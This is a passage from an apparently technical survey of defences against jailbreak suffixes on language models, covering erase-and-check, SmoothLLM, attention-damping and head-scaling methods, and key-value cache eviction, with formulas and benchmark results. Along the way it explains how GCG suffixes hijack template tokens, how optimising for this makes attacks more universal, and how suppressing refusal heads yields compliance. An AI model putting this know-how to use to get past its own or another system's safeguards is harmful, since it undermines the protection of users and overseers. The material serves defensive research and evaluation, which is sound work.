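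To measure the effect on harmless use, the researchers ran standard benchmarks with and without ASF. Accuracy changed by −1.5% to +0.8% on questions that test truthfulness and on school mathematics. It fell more on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a short passage (3.0% and 3.4% on two models), and on WinoGrande, where it works out which of two things a sentence refers to (3.9% and 5.1%).

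Khachaturov and Mullins attribute most of the changes to randomness in the generated answers and noise in the datasets. Random generation can't explain the two larger losses, because those benchmarks compare the model's probabilities for fixed answers. More likely, ASF sometimes deleted a segment the model needed. The losses are modest, but none of the benchmarks tests programming or languages other than English, where a classifier trained on English instructions seems most likely to make mistakes.

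### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

In its basic form, Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check procedure runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. It does not need to find where the suffix begins.

This simple design comes with a certificate, a proof that it holds against every attack within a stated limit. For any harmful request P and any suffix s of at most d tokens:

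Pr[erase-and-check flags P + s] ≥ Pr[the filter flags P]

To see why, suppose the suffix has 12 tokens and d is 20. After the procedure has erased 12 tokens, only the original request remains, and the filter checks it. One flag is enough to block the prompt, whatever the other checks find, so erase-and-check catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches the request alone. The same holds for any suffix of up to d tokens. Averaging extends the result to accuracy on any collection of requests.

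The proof doesn't depend on what the suffix contains, so it covers both fluent suffixes and gibberish, even if they come from methods nobody has invented yet. A developer can work out the guaranteed detection rate by running the filter on a set of plain harmful requests, without generating any attacks.

Kumar and colleagues did this with two filters. Llama 2, which they instructed to reply "harmful" or "not harmful", flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained on 400 of those requests, flagged all of the remaining 120. The certified accuracies are therefore 92% and 100%, whatever the value of d.

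The 100% detection rate may overstate the filter's accuracy. A filter that misses 2.5% of harmful requests would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 120. More importantly, the training and test requests came from the same collection, so DistilBERT might miss a harmful request written in a different style. The certificate would then guarantee nothing, because it only extends the filter's accuracy on bare requests to requests with a suffix.

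The guarantee also covers only suffixes of up to d tokens, so a suffix of 21 tokens is not covered when d is 20. The defence counts length with its own tokenizer, and a string that is 20 tokens long for the attacked model may be longer for the defence. A developer should therefore set d somewhat higher than the longest suffix they expect, although each increase adds checks.

### The cost of checking every deletion

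Kumar and colleagues define three modes. Suffix mode covers text added at the end. Insertion mode covers one block of added tokens anywhere in the prompt, so the procedure has to try deleting every block of up to d tokens. Infusion mode covers added tokens scattered through the prompt, which means trying every set of up to d tokens. In each mode, one of the deletions removes exactly the attacker's tokens, so the proof still works and the certified accuracies stay the same. But the number of checks grows very quickly. For a prompt of 50 tokens, including whatever the attacker added, it is:

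| Mode | Most tokens erased | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 20 | 21 |
| Insertion, one block | 20 | 811 |
| Infusion | 2 | 1,276 |
| Infusion | 6 | about 18.3 million |

The 1,276 checks cover the full prompt, 50 versions with one token removed and 1,225 with two removed. To cover 20 scattered tokens, the procedure would have to try removing about 47 trillion sets of exactly 20, as well as all the smaller sets. Kumar and colleagues proposed infusion mode to show that their method could be extended, and knew of no attack that scattered its tokens. There is now such an attack, by Jeong and colleagues, but infusion mode is far too slow to certify a defence against 20 scattered tokens.

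More checks also make it more likely that a harmless prompt is flagged by mistake. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts, and its errors are independent. With 21 checks, the procedure would flag 1 − 0.995^21 of harmless prompts, or about 10%. With 811 checks, it would flag 98%.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because shortened versions of a prompt are mostly the same text. That usually helps, since a filter that judges one version correctly will probably judge the next one correctly too. But deletion can create a harmful meaning. For example, removing the last few words of "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", an ordinary programming question, leaves "How do I kill a child".

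Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by adding shortened safe prompts, labelled as safe, to DistilBERT's training data. In insertion mode with blocks of up to 30 tokens, the procedure then wrongly flagged only two of 120 safe prompts. With Llama 2, which had no such training, they stopped at 12 tokens because its accuracy was falling and the checks took too long.

The safe prompts in these tests averaged about 14 tokens, and none was longer than 33. ChatGPT wrote them, and the published examples are general-knowledge questions. Even on prompts this short, infusion mode with DistilBERT took 4.6 seconds per prompt for up to four erased tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. With d = 20, a 2,000-token prompt would need 39,811 checks in insertion mode but only 21 in suffix mode. Suffix mode is the only one of the three that looks practical for long prompts.

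The researchers also developed three variants that need less computation but have no certificate, and tested them against a version of GCG adapted to fool the DistilBERT filter. Without erasing, 20 added tokens got every harmful request past the filter.

- RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened versions. With a sample of 30%, it caught more than 90% of the attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt.
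- GreedyEC repeatedly deletes whichever token raises the filter's harm score most. With nine rounds of deletion, it caught over 94% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts. It doesn't need to know where the attacker put the added text.
- GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to delete. It caught 76% after 100 steps.

RandEC's result is encouraging because the filter must often have recognised requests that still had some suffix tokens attached or had lost a few of their own words, which the certificate doesn't cover. With d = 20, a 30% sample contains six of the 20 shortened versions, so it includes the exact original request only 30% of the time. However, the attack was aimed at the filter alone, and an attacker who took the erasing into account might do better.

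Erase-and-check blocks a prompt if even one version of it is flagged, so false positives accumulate. Requiring a majority of the versions to be flagged as harmful would reduce them but would also weaken the guarantee, as Kumar and colleagues show. With d = 20, the vote covers 21 versions. If the suffix has 11 tokens, 11 of those versions still contain some of it, and in the worst case the filter passes all of them. Those 11 versions are a majority, so a vote can certify suffixes of at most ten tokens.

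### Altering copies of the prompt and taking a vote

SmoothLLM also uses a vote, but on the main model's answers. It relies on GCG suffixes being fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing 10% of the characters in a suffix brought the attack success rate below 1% for some types of change. The suffix's location isn't known in advance, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt.

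SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each, by inserting new characters, swapping existing ones for random ones, or overwriting one continuous patch. The model answers every copy. A judge then labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns a random answer from the larger group.

For GCG, the judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as jailbroken. This rule also mislabels ordinary answers to harmless questions, but that does no harm because SmoothLLM returns an answer of whichever kind is in the majority. In this form, SmoothLLM relies on the model to refuse once the suffix has stopped working, as ASF does, and doesn't block prompts itself.

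Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-13B and 51% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With character swaps and more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters swapped, reduced it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The rates with the defence may overstate the attack's success, because the judge was crude. When heavy changes led the model to reply that the prompt contained unrelated words and symbols, the judge could count that reply as a successful attack.

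Robey and colleagues also compared SmoothLLM with two simpler defences, a perplexity filter and a filter that deletes every word not found in a dictionary. They used GCG and PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The table gives average attack success rates over Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.75% | 53% |
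| Deleting non-dictionary words | 3.75% | 53% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.5% | 35.75% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.75% | 21.25% |

Deleting unknown words, one of the simplest deletion filters, removed most of GCG's effect. On Vicuna, GCG still succeeded 10% of the time, probably because its suffixes also contain real words. The filter had no effect on PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary language. SmoothLLM, which needs ten full answers for every prompt, did best against PAIR but no better than the perplexity filter against GCG. Pratap and colleagues later found that neither SmoothLLM nor erase-and-check protects consistently against semantic jailbreaks.

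Random changes also damage harmless prompts. Robey and colleagues measured this with PIQA, a test of practical common sense with two options per question. They highlight a fairly mild loss, in which Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and patches covering 5% of the text. Swaps, the type of change behind the headline results on GCG, did more harm. With ten copies and 5% of the characters swapped, accuracy fell to 62.1%, so the model lost over half of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, the same setting reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 33.8% to 23.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers describe the defended and undefended scores on this test as particularly close, which seems too generous.

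One proposed variant treats a prompt as an attack that got through only if every altered copy produces a jailbroken answer, and otherwise returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt. It reportedly fully preserved performance on an instruction-following test and still stopped nearly all GCG attacks. It is hard to see how the rule, as described, could do both, because when the altered copies of an attacked prompt lead to refusals, it would return the answer to the original prompt, with its suffix intact. A developer who wants to use this variant should check the published code and repeat the test.

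*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that preserve the meaning.

### What SmoothLLM's certificate requires

SmoothLLM has a certificate too, but it rests on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. Take a prompt of m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and suppose that each copy has M characters swapped for different ones. The probability α that one copy defeats the attack is then the probability that at least k of the M changes land in the suffix:

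α = Σ_{i=k}^{min(M, m_S)} C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies defeat the attack:

Pr[success] = Σ_{t=⌈N/2⌉}^{N} C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^{N−t}

The formula for α in *SmoothLLM* mistakenly has M in place of the first m_S inside the sum, so its probabilities don't add up to one. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) uses the correct term.

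The result depends heavily on k. With 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix (the averages for the attacks on Llama 2), 5% of characters swapped and ten copies:

| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | One copy defeats the attack (α) | The vote defeats the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 53% | 69% |
| 8 | 1% | almost never |

At this setting, each copy has only eight changed characters, so a suffix that still works after seven changes will nearly always get past the defence. The operator can raise q, but this also does more damage to harmless prompts.

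Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether real attacks are k-unstable, using GCG and PAIR on two 7-billion-parameter models. Attack success declined gradually as they changed more characters, with no threshold at which attacks suddenly stopped working. In the curve they fitted for GCG on Llama 2 with patches, the success rate starts at about 21%, falls to 9.7% after ten changed characters, and levels off at around 4%. With swaps, the fitted rate fell to about 4% after only six changes.

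They therefore propose a weaker assumption, that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. This multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε. The weaker assumption describes the data better, but a developer has to estimate ε from known attacks, so the bound may not hold for new attacks, which may be less fragile.

Erase-and-check has the stronger certificate because its guarantee depends on whether the filter recognises the bare request. The defender can measure this in advance, and the attacker can't affect it by changing the suffix. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how fragile the suffix is, and the attacker chooses the suffix. Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that optimised GCG against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM, and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one attempt by the people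 who built the defence. Neither certificate covers an attacker who rewords the request itself.

### Deleting, warning or refusing

When a filter flags text, the operator can delete it, warn the user or refuse the whole prompt. This choice may well affect mostly users who sent harmless prompts, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day and 100 of them contain a jailbreak suffix. A filter that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 1,094 prompts, of which 999, or 91%, are harmless.

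With the same classifier, refusing a prompt stops at least as many attacks as deleting the suspicious text, because the filter has to detect only one part of the suffix to refuse but must remove every part that matters when deleting. In the "involves grammar" case, ASF had found most of the suffix, and its warning mode would have stopped the attack. Khachaturov and Mullins report attack success only for deletion, so the 16.9% figure for GPT-3.5 probably understates how well their classifier could work as a blocking filter.

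Erase-and-check is also better suited to refusing a prompt than to deleting its suffix. The version of the prompt that triggers the filter may still contain part of the suffix or lack part of the request, so it doesn't reliably show where to cut.

Deletion makes more sense when the suspicious text didn't come from the user. If an assistant is summarising an email that contains hidden instructions, refusing would deny the user a summary because of something a stranger wrote. The assistant can instead delete the passage, complete the task and tell the user what it left out. Khachaturov and Mullins consider a similar case, in which an attacker adds a suffix to someone else's harmless prompt.

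Silent deletion has a serious disadvantage for prompts that users write themselves, because it gives no sign to the user or the model that anything is missing. People often write an instruction first and then the material it refers to. A request to explain an error message, followed by the message, has the same structure as a harmful request with a GCG suffix, since both are a readable sentence followed by strange text. Some of ASF's training suffixes also look like fragments of code.

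What a wrong deletion does depends on the material:

- In code, one missing line can change what a program does. A user who asks for a security review might get a reassuring answer about a function whose unsafe line the filter removed.
- In mathematics, losing a condition such as x > 0 can change the solution, and the working will still look correct.
- In a translation request, the foreign sentence is the part that an English-trained classifier is most likely to find odd. If the filter deletes it, the model may ask for the text, which at least reveals the mistake. If it deletes one sentence out of ten, the user may never notice.

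SmoothLLM doesn't delete text, but it causes related problems because, in its standard form, it answers one of several altered copies of the prompt. Altering 5% of a 500-character function changes 25 characters, which will usually break the function, and changing one digit in a formula changes the question.

Warning the user avoids most of the silent errors. The service can show which passage it flagged and offer to continue without it, or ask for a rephrased prompt. It shouldn't send the original just because the user confirms it, since an attacker would confirm too. It is safer to send disputed prompts to a slower second check, as with CPD, and let through those that pass. Khachaturov and Mullins suggest using ASF this way too. A false positive then only delays a harmless user briefly, provided the second check is correct.

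## How a suffix takes over attention, and defences that weaken its hold

An operator who controls the model can reduce the influence that parts of the prompt have on the answer, instead of deleting suspicious text. Doing this well requires knowing how a suffix gets its influence, which researchers have worked out in most detail for GCG.

### The route through the closing template tokens

Information from a suffix can reach the answer in two ways. The model can attend to the suffix directly while it writes, or the closing template tokens can pick up information from the suffix first and pass it on. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the second route, mainly on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In 1,000 successful GCG attacks, they blocked only the attention from the template tokens to the suffix, and the attacks mostly failed.

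The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones, then copied what the template tokens had drawn from the suffix in each successful attack into the failed one. This could make the failed attack succeed. The first experiment suggests that a GCG attack needs this flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens, and the second suggests that the flow can be enough for an attack to succeed.

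The template tokens come immediately before the answer, and the answer's first few words largely determine whether the model refuses. A suffix that controls what the template tokens contain therefore needs little further influence.

### Measuring how much of the output comes from the suffix

Attention weights alone are a poor measure of influence, because a token can have a large weight and a small value vector. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead measure what each token adds. At a given layer, the attention output at a template token is a sum of contributions, one from each earlier token (its weight times its value vector, added up over the heads). If c is the whole sum and c_S is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance can be written as:

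D_S = (c_S · c) / (c · c)

The suffix's dominance is its share of the output, measured along the output's direction. Suppose the suffix contributes the vector (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix's dominance is 12/16 = 0.75 and the request's is 0.25. The score correctly excludes the second components because they cancel.

GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of suffix in the comparison. Dominance also correlated with the number of requests a GCG suffix unlocked (0.55, and 0.62 on Qwen 2.5), which partly explains why some work on many requests and others on few. The correlations are moderate, so much of the difference between suffixes must have other causes.

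If dominance makes a suffix more general, attackers should gain by searching for suffixes with more of it. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this and made GCG's suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases, without extra computation. This result is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, and it also gives attackers a better method.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks, which are tokens that draw far more attention than their content would explain. The first token of a prompt and punctuation marks are often sinks too. Strengthening the influence of the suffix sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced attack success by up to 84%. Both figures are relative changes.

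### Damping the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned their finding into a defence called hijacking suppression. It takes the contributions that the tokens of the user's message make to the closing template tokens and multiplies the strongest 1% by 0.1. It requires no training, no classifier and no knowledge of where the suffix is.

The attack success rate fell from about 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. The researchers chose the attacks in the test set to give that 60% starting rate, so it doesn't show how often GCG works on these models. The share of successful attacks that still worked is more useful, at about 15% on Gemma 2, 27% on Qwen 2.5 and 40% on Llama 3.1. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on AlpacaEval fell only slightly.

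This removes only part of the suffix's influence. The suffix stays in the prompt, its weaker contributions keep their full strength, and the model can still attend to it while writing. Suppose a template token receives 10 units, 2 from the request and 8 from the suffix, and 6 of the suffix's 8 come from a few very strong contributions. Damping those 6 units to 0.6 leaves the suffix with 2.6 units out of 4.6, so its share falls from 80% to 57%. That may or may not be enough for the model to recognise the request and refuse.

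Damping contributions does less harm than deleting text when the defence makes a wrong choice. If it damps the contributions of a line of code by mistake, the line is still there for the model to read. But an attacker who knows the rule could look for a suffix that spreads its influence over many moderate contributions. GCG can search for such a suffix if the attacker includes this property in the objective.

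### Falling attention to the harmful request

If a suffix takes a large share of the attention, less is left for the request. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this loss with an attention rate. For each head, they added up the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to the harmful request, and divided the total by what the request receives when the user sends it alone. A rate of 0.3 means the request keeps 30% of its usual attention.

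The experiment ran GCG for 2,000 steps on 100 AdvBench requests with 60-token suffixes, on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Gemma 2 9B, the median rate was about 0.8 at the start of the search and about 0.3 at the end. The starting value is below 1 because even a suffix that doesn't work yet takes some attention from the request. The suffix's length stayed the same throughout the search, so length doesn't explain the further fall.

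The evidence for other attacks is weaker. AutoDAN (here the version that evolves whole prompts) and in-context attacks don't start from a harmless version and improve it one token at a time, so there is no starting version to compare with the finished attack. Hu and colleagues made substitutes by replacing a random share of the attack text with the letter "x", from all of it down to none. As they restored more of the text, attack success rose and the attention rate fell.

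That pattern fits their explanation, but any meaningful text would probably draw more attention than a row of x's. A comparison with harmless text of the same length would show how much of the fall is specific to jailbreaks. The in-context attacks were also mild, with only eight examples each because longer prompts didn't fit in GPU memory, while such attacks can use hundreds.

Attention to the request could also fall during a successful attack without being the reason it succeeds. The GCG experiments that block and restore a route test the suspected cause by changing it, while measuring attention rates shows only a correlation. Defences that evict low-attention tokens rely on the same kind of measurement.

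### Sharpening the attention distribution

Hu and colleagues' defence, Attention Sharpening, divides each attention score on a prompt token by a temperature T below 1 before the model converts the scores into weights. If s_i is the score of prompt token i and A is the total attention that the prompt would normally receive, the new weight is:

w′_i = A · exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

The total attention on the prompt stays the same, but more of it goes to the tokens that already received the most. With T = 0.4, a split of 75% to 25% between two tokens becomes 94% to 6%.

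Sharpening helps the request only if the request already gets more attention than the suffix. Otherwise, it shifts even more attention to the suffix. Hu and colleagues argue that the defence works either way, because the model either attends to the harmful request and refuses, or attends to it too little to give a useful harmful answer. An operator can't choose which of these happens, and the second could also make the model overlook a harmless question followed by a long document.

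An attacker can also run GCG directly against the sharpened model. Averaged over the four models, GCG succeeded 42% of the time without the defence, 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Most of this drop came from models that were easy to attack. On Qwen 2.5, the success rate fell from 63% to 11% at T = 0.2, while on Llama 3.1 it fell only from 11% to 9%. The lower temperature also made answers to harmless prompts worse.

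Some of the apparent robustness may come from GCG's search being less effective, rather than from the model being harder to jailbreak. GCG relies on gradients, which are less informative when the distribution is very sharp, because small changes in the scores barely affect it. Running an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as PAIR, against the sharpened model would help test this.

### Shrinking the tokens that push towards agreement

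Token Highlighter, an earlier defence by the same researchers, works on the input to the first layer. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, start from the observation that jailbroken answers usually open by agreeing to help. They use this to find the tokens responsible:

1. The model computes the probability of the fixed reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." given the user's prompt. The negative logarithm of this probability is called the affirmation loss.
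2. The defence computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. The length of the gradient shows how strongly a small change to that token would affect the agreement.
3. It selects the quarter of the tokens with the longest gradients and multiplies their embeddings by a factor β between 0 and 1. The model then answers the modified prompt.

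Setting β to 0 would erase the selected embeddings, which the researchers treat as equivalent to deleting the tokens. They used 0.3 for Vicuna-7B and 0.5 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models rescale every token's vector to a standard size before each attention layer, so the first layer receives almost the same input after an embedding is shrunk. The shrinking affects later layers more, because the information that each layer adds at that position now outweighs the original token. The method is therefore probably better described as blurring the selected tokens than as making them weaker.

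Hu and colleagues tested this defence on 100 requests with six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, an in-context attack and AIM, a hand-written role-play. On Vicuna, average attack success fell from 73.0% to 14.2%, compared with 24.3% for the best of the other defences that kept answer quality high. Llama 2 was too hard to attack for the comparison to be informative. Shrinking random tokens worked less well than shrinking those chosen using gradients, so the gradients do help identify tokens that matter.

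In the published examples, all the tokens selected from a GCG prompt were in the suffix. In prompts from TAP, they included the role-play and the instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here is". In harmless prompts, they were mostly words and punctuation such as "How", "Please" and the question mark, which may be why blurring them did little damage.

When Token Highlighter was combined with a system prompt that reminds Vicuna to behave responsibly, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.3 cut attack success from 36.2% to 2.3%. It also reduced the AlpacaEval win rate, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model, from 65.3% to 53.6%. Adapting the attacks to Token Highlighter raised their success on Vicuna by 10 percentage points for GCG and 4 for TAP.

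### Sharpening compared with Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM

*Attention Slipping* compares the two methods with SmoothLLM on newer models. The test set contains only prompts that had already succeeded, drawn from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and the eight-example attack, so the attack success rate without a defence is 100%.

| Model | Attack success: Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
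| Mistral-7B | 75% | 76% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 64% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 28% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Average | 51% | 48% | 29% |
| Average win rate (83.2 without a defence) | 80.7 | 82.9 | 66.1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that their two methods balance safety and usefulness better. SmoothLLM does severely reduce answer quality, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers meant to tune the defences to similar attack success rates, and SmoothLLM's rate ended up far lower because even the mildest setting they tried, changing 12.5% of the characters, was stronger than the other two defences. A fairer test would have included SmoothLLM with fewer changes.

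Token Highlighter comes out slightly ahead of Sharpening on both measures, but it needs an extra forward and backward pass through the model and memory to store gradients. Sharpening adds no passes. With either method, about half of the jailbreaks that had succeeded without a defence still worked, and three quarters did on Mistral. An operator could use these methods to make attacks less reliable, but couldn't depend on them alone.

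### What happens in individual attention heads

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found evidence that a suffix actively pushes the model away from refusing, rather than only crowding out the request. They used the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found by subtracting a model's average internal state on harmless instructions from its average state on harmful ones. A model whose state lies far along this direction tends to refuse.

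Yin and colleagues traced the direction to individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks of the same requests by GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot prompts and PAIR. About 20 heads in each model, mostly in the first four layers, supported refusal on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks. A similar number, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to the jailbreaks.

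The request's words contributed about equally to both groups of heads. The difference came from the attack text, which pushed the first group down by about 1.5 standard deviations and the second up by about as much. The model's internal signal that something is wrong is therefore weaker but still present. In Llama 2, average activation in the middle layers was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 for successful attacks.

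To test whether suppressing the vulnerable heads can cause a jailbreak, the researchers subtracted the refusal signal from those heads while the model read plain harmful requests. With eight heads altered, Llama 3 complied with 95.0% of the requests and Llama 2 with 81.6%. Altering about 20 random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few heads can therefore be enough for a jailbreak, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that real attacks depend on it. Random heads are also a weak comparison, because most of them have little to do with refusal. Subtracting the same signal from refusal-related heads that attacks don't affect would have better tested whether the vulnerable ones are special.

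If a signal of harm survives, a defence can detect it instead of trying to restore the refusal. Yin and colleagues built a detector that does this without any training. Across ten datasets, its average F1 score was 0.888 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a trained guard model. With Llama-2-7B it was only 0.752, so anyone using the detector should test it on the exact model they run.

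### Learning which heads to scale

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, let training decide which heads matter. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads and multiplies each one's output by a factor between one fifth and five, so it can weaken some heads and strengthen others. The factor depends on the head's query vector at each token, so the same head can have a different factor in another prompt or at another position:

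α = exp( log 5 · tanh( q · w / √d + b ) )

Here q is the query vector rescaled to a standard size, d is its length, and w and b are learned for each head. The training examples pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with the model's normal answers. Training adjusts the choice of heads and their factors together.

The scaling applies only while the model reads the prompt, and it affects the answer through the altered keys and values in the cache. In the researchers' measurements, generation was about 3% slower. Training took about a minute on average with 30 examples.

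The tests used five models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and 2,115 harmful prompts in nine categories. The table gives averages over the models, and its last column covers questions such as "How do I shoot a goal in football?". DDPO, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, adds a learned vector at one layer.

| Defence and training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary prompts answered | Harmless but alarming prompts refused |
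|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| AttentionSwitch, 30 | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| AttentionSwitch, 120 | 99.1% | 96.8% | 13.0% |
| DDPO, 30 | 96.0% | 91.2% | 12.2% |
| DDPO, 120 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 9.3% |

With 30 examples, AttentionSwitch's advantage over DDPO comes almost entirely from how it treats harmless prompts. Its MMLU scores stayed at about 57.7, while DDPO's fell to about 55. Making the factors depend on the prompt mattered more than the joint training that the researchers emphasise. The rejection rate was 82.9% with fixed factors and 92.7% when the researchers chose the heads first and then trained prompt-dependent factors.

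Six of the nine categories are of one kind, strings that a program optimises using gradients, including GCG. The other three are plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks and PAIR. The training data contained plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG, so PAIR is the only test on an unfamiliar kind of attack. With 120 training examples, AttentionSwitch rejected 92.3% of PAIR's prompts on OpenChat, compared with 30.2% without a defence.

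Hand-written jailbreaks were the hardest to reject when training data was scarce. With 30 training examples, only five of them hand-written, the defence rejected 73% of hand-written jailbreaks on DeepSeek and 74% on OpenChat. With 120 examples, it rejected 99% and 94%. A team that tries this method should probably collect varied natural-language attacks rather than more GCG strings.

Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against models protected by a version of the defence trained on 15 plain harmful and 15 harmless prompts. On average, GCG succeeded on 11% of requests and PAIR on 18%, compared with 30% and 51% without the defence. On Llama 3.1, PAIR's success rate fell only from 28.5% to 21.7%, and with 235 requests, part of that drop could be chance.

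### Which findings extend beyond GCG

The strongest evidence about the mechanism covers the narrowest set of attacks:

| Finding or defence | Attacks | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks depend on the route from suffix to template tokens | GCG | Mainly Gemma 2 2B |
| Hijacking suppression | GCG | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 |
| Attention to the request falls | GCG, AutoDAN, eight-example prompts | Four models, 7–9B |
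| Attack text suppresses refusal heads | GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot, PAIR, pooled | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Attention Sharpening | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, eight-example prompts, pooled | Four models, 7–9B |
| Token Highlighter | Those four and TAP, AIM, pooled | Six models, 7–9B |
| AttentionSwitch | Nine categories, reported separately | Five models, 7–27B |

The pooled results don't show which attacks Sharpening stops, which is what a designer most needs to know. If it stopped every GCG prompt and no PAIR prompt, a test set with equal numbers of both would show a 50% success rate, the same as if it stopped half of each. The head analysis also pools attacks, so it doesn't show whether a role-play suppresses the same heads as a GCG suffix. Out of about 10,000 attacks, only 378 on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 met the researchers' conditions for that analysis.

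Hijacking suppression is the method I would least expect to carry over.

This defence damps the strongest contributions from anywhere in the user's message. In a GCG prompt those mostly come from the suffix, but in a role-play they may come from the words that state the harmful request. Damping them could weaken the signal that makes the model refuse. The same could happen with a short harmful request that contains no attack text, so an operator should check that the defence doesn't make the model more likely to answer plain harmful requests.

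A defence can also work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. When Hu and colleagues strengthened SmoothLLM or Token Highlighter, attention to the request recovered and GCG succeeded less often. But both defences damage the suffix, and a damaged suffix would draw less attention whether or not the attack worked by taking attention away from the request. AttentionSwitch learns from examples of refusal, so it doesn't depend on any explanation of attention takeover. Its results on PAIR are the best evidence here that scaling attention can help against attacks in ordinary language.

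## Evicting tokens from the key-value cache

Damping or sharpening attention leaves every token of the prompt in the key-value cache, so the model can still attend to all of them. RobustKV evicts some of the tokens from the cache to try to remove the harmful request.

Researchers have tested memory-saving cache compression against more kinds of jailbreak than later papers have tried on RobustKV. Compression stops attacks in some experiments but makes them succeed more often in others.

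### How RobustKV chooses what to evict

RobustKV assumes that the request's tokens are among those that receive the least attention. Ni and Lao describe how it ranks the tokens, and Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, describe how it processes the prompt twice. Together, the steps are:

1. The model reads the whole prompt, and the defence records how much attention each token receives.
2. The defence ranks the tokens and drops the lowest, typically 20%.
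3. The model recomputes the cache from the remaining tokens and writes its answer.

The recomputation matters because the suffix and the closing template tokens attended to the request during the first pass, so their cache entries still contain information about it. In the second pass, no token can attend to the evicted tokens.

Suppose a prompt has 60 tokens, 20 of which are the harmful request, and RobustKV evicts 12. If attention were unrelated to which tokens belong to the request, RobustKV would evict 12 × 20/60 = 4 request tokens on average, and the model could probably still interpret the request. If the attack has pushed the request to the bottom of the attention ranking, perhaps 10 of the 12 evicted tokens belong to it. Half of the request then remains, and the outcome depends on which half. In a request to forge a passport, losing "forge" and "passport" matters much more than losing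 "please" and "a".

Even a perfect ranking would leave eight request tokens in this example. RobustKV can remove more tokens when the attack text is longer, and in a 300-token prompt it evicts 60, enough to remove the whole request. So if the ranking is right, the defence should work better against long wrappers than against short suffixes.

A developer can check the ranking because the position of the request is known in a test attack. In the 60-token example, random eviction would remove eight or more request tokens only about 1% of the time, so a small set of prompts would show whether the ranking singles out the request.

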